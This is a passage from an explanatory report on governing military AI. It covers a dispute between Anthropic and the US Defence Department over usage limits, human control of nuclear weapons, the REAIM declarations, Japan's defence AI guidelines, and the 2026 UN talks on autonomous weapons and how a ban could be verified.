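There is no public evidence that any developer's model now runs a fully autonomous lethal weapon or a programme of mass surveillance in the United States. Since such programmes would be secret, the lack of evidence does little to show whether they exist. Ordinary military work clearly did move to competitors, but not at once. The military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. By 20 November Michael said the Department no longer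 used Claude for "war activities".

In the same interview, Michael said that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. This conflicts with RedState's account, in which Anthropic had allowed weapons development. If the dispute was only about the two exclusions, the Department gave up a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities" over uses it may not have planned.

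Anthropic told the court that if all the government's measures stood, it could lose half or more of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Lin's rulings prevented much of this, and Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The limits were therefore a costly signal that Anthropic could afford. They are better evidence of its resolve than its promise to pause, because Anthropic kept them even when that became expensive. But they did little to constrain the army, which could buy similar models from several other companies.

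### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The statement is not a treaty and binds neither government. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still assess whether missiles are on their way and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might accept the recommendation, in which case human control would be largely a formality.

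A breach would be very hard to detect. Nuclear command systems are among any state's most closely guarded secrets, and inspectors who could examine the software might also learn how to disable it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that kept a small crew of officers in the chain of command and was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. The Western public did not learn about it until the early 1990s.

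The promise may hold anyway, because each leader has a strong interest in keeping the decision with humans. A machine that launched by mistake would be as disastrous for its owner as for the enemy. That interest would change if a government came to fear a first strike so fast that no human could respond. The wording might still help American and Chinese officials discuss early-warning systems. An accident is more likely to come from those systems than from a deliberate decision to hand over control.

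### Summit declarations and Japan's guidelines

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits have produced broader promises, but with less support from the great powers. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers did not invite Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

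The 2026 declaration's principles include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, testing and risk assessment. The declaration is not binding, and signatories share information about their oversight only where they think national security allows it. A state could ignore most of the principles without anyone outside its armed forces finding out. The Dutch defence minister described the choice facing governments as a prisoner's dilemma.

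The declarations may be more useful inside the states that sign them, where officials can cite them when writing rules for their own forces. Japan's defence ministry went further in June 2025 by publishing guidelines for developing defence equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, depending on how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. A high-risk project must then pass a legal and policy review and a technical review. The ministry will not allow the development of lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

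The guidelines bind the ministry's own projects, but they are not law, and a later minister could revise them far more easily than parliament could amend Article 9. The reviewers also work for the ministry, though they can stop a project before anyone builds the weapon, which no summit can do. Neighbouring countries would learn of a breach only if the ministry published detailed reviews, someone leaked them, or the weapon appeared in service.

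### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts settled on the elements of a possible agreement but did not say whether it should be binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

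Campaigners hoped the convention's review conference in November would turn this into a treaty negotiation. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

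When the conference ended in Geneva on 21 November, the parties agreed to keep working on a possible agreement until 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. More than 100 states had wanted a treaty. Russia obstructed tougher limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying reports by The Guardian. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block a commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant step but admitted that it fell short of the secretary-general's hopes.

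The war in Ukraine helps explain why armies resist a ban. Both sides jam the radio links that let pilots control their drones. A drone that can recognise and follow its target in the last few hundred metres can still hit it after losing contact, so each improvement in jamming makes autonomy more valuable. By contrast, states accepted the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before any army depended on them.

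A ban would also be hard to check, because the same drone can attack with or without a human's approval, depending on its software. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often does not show how much humans were involved in a particular attack. The wreckage would not show this either. Inspectors could examine stored weapons, but an army could change the software afterwards.

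The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Armies would record the data from each attack, including the human order, and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record with an international body. The record could stay secret. If another state questioned the attack, the army could release the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This would help an honest government clear itself, but a dishonest one could claim that it had lost the record or had never made the attack.

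Even a record of human approval may not prove that a human chose the target. Journalists reported that Israel used systems called Lavender and The Gospel to suggest people and buildings to attack in Gaza. These are not autonomous weapons, because humans approve the targets, but Prompt Media warns that operators may come to approve the suggestions automatically. An army could therefore comply with a ban on autonomous weapons and still let software choose most of its targets.

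The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not block it. Other governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the mine ban still greatly reduced production and trade. Members can also leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would withdraw from the mine treaty, because they feared a Russian invasion and Russia had never joined.
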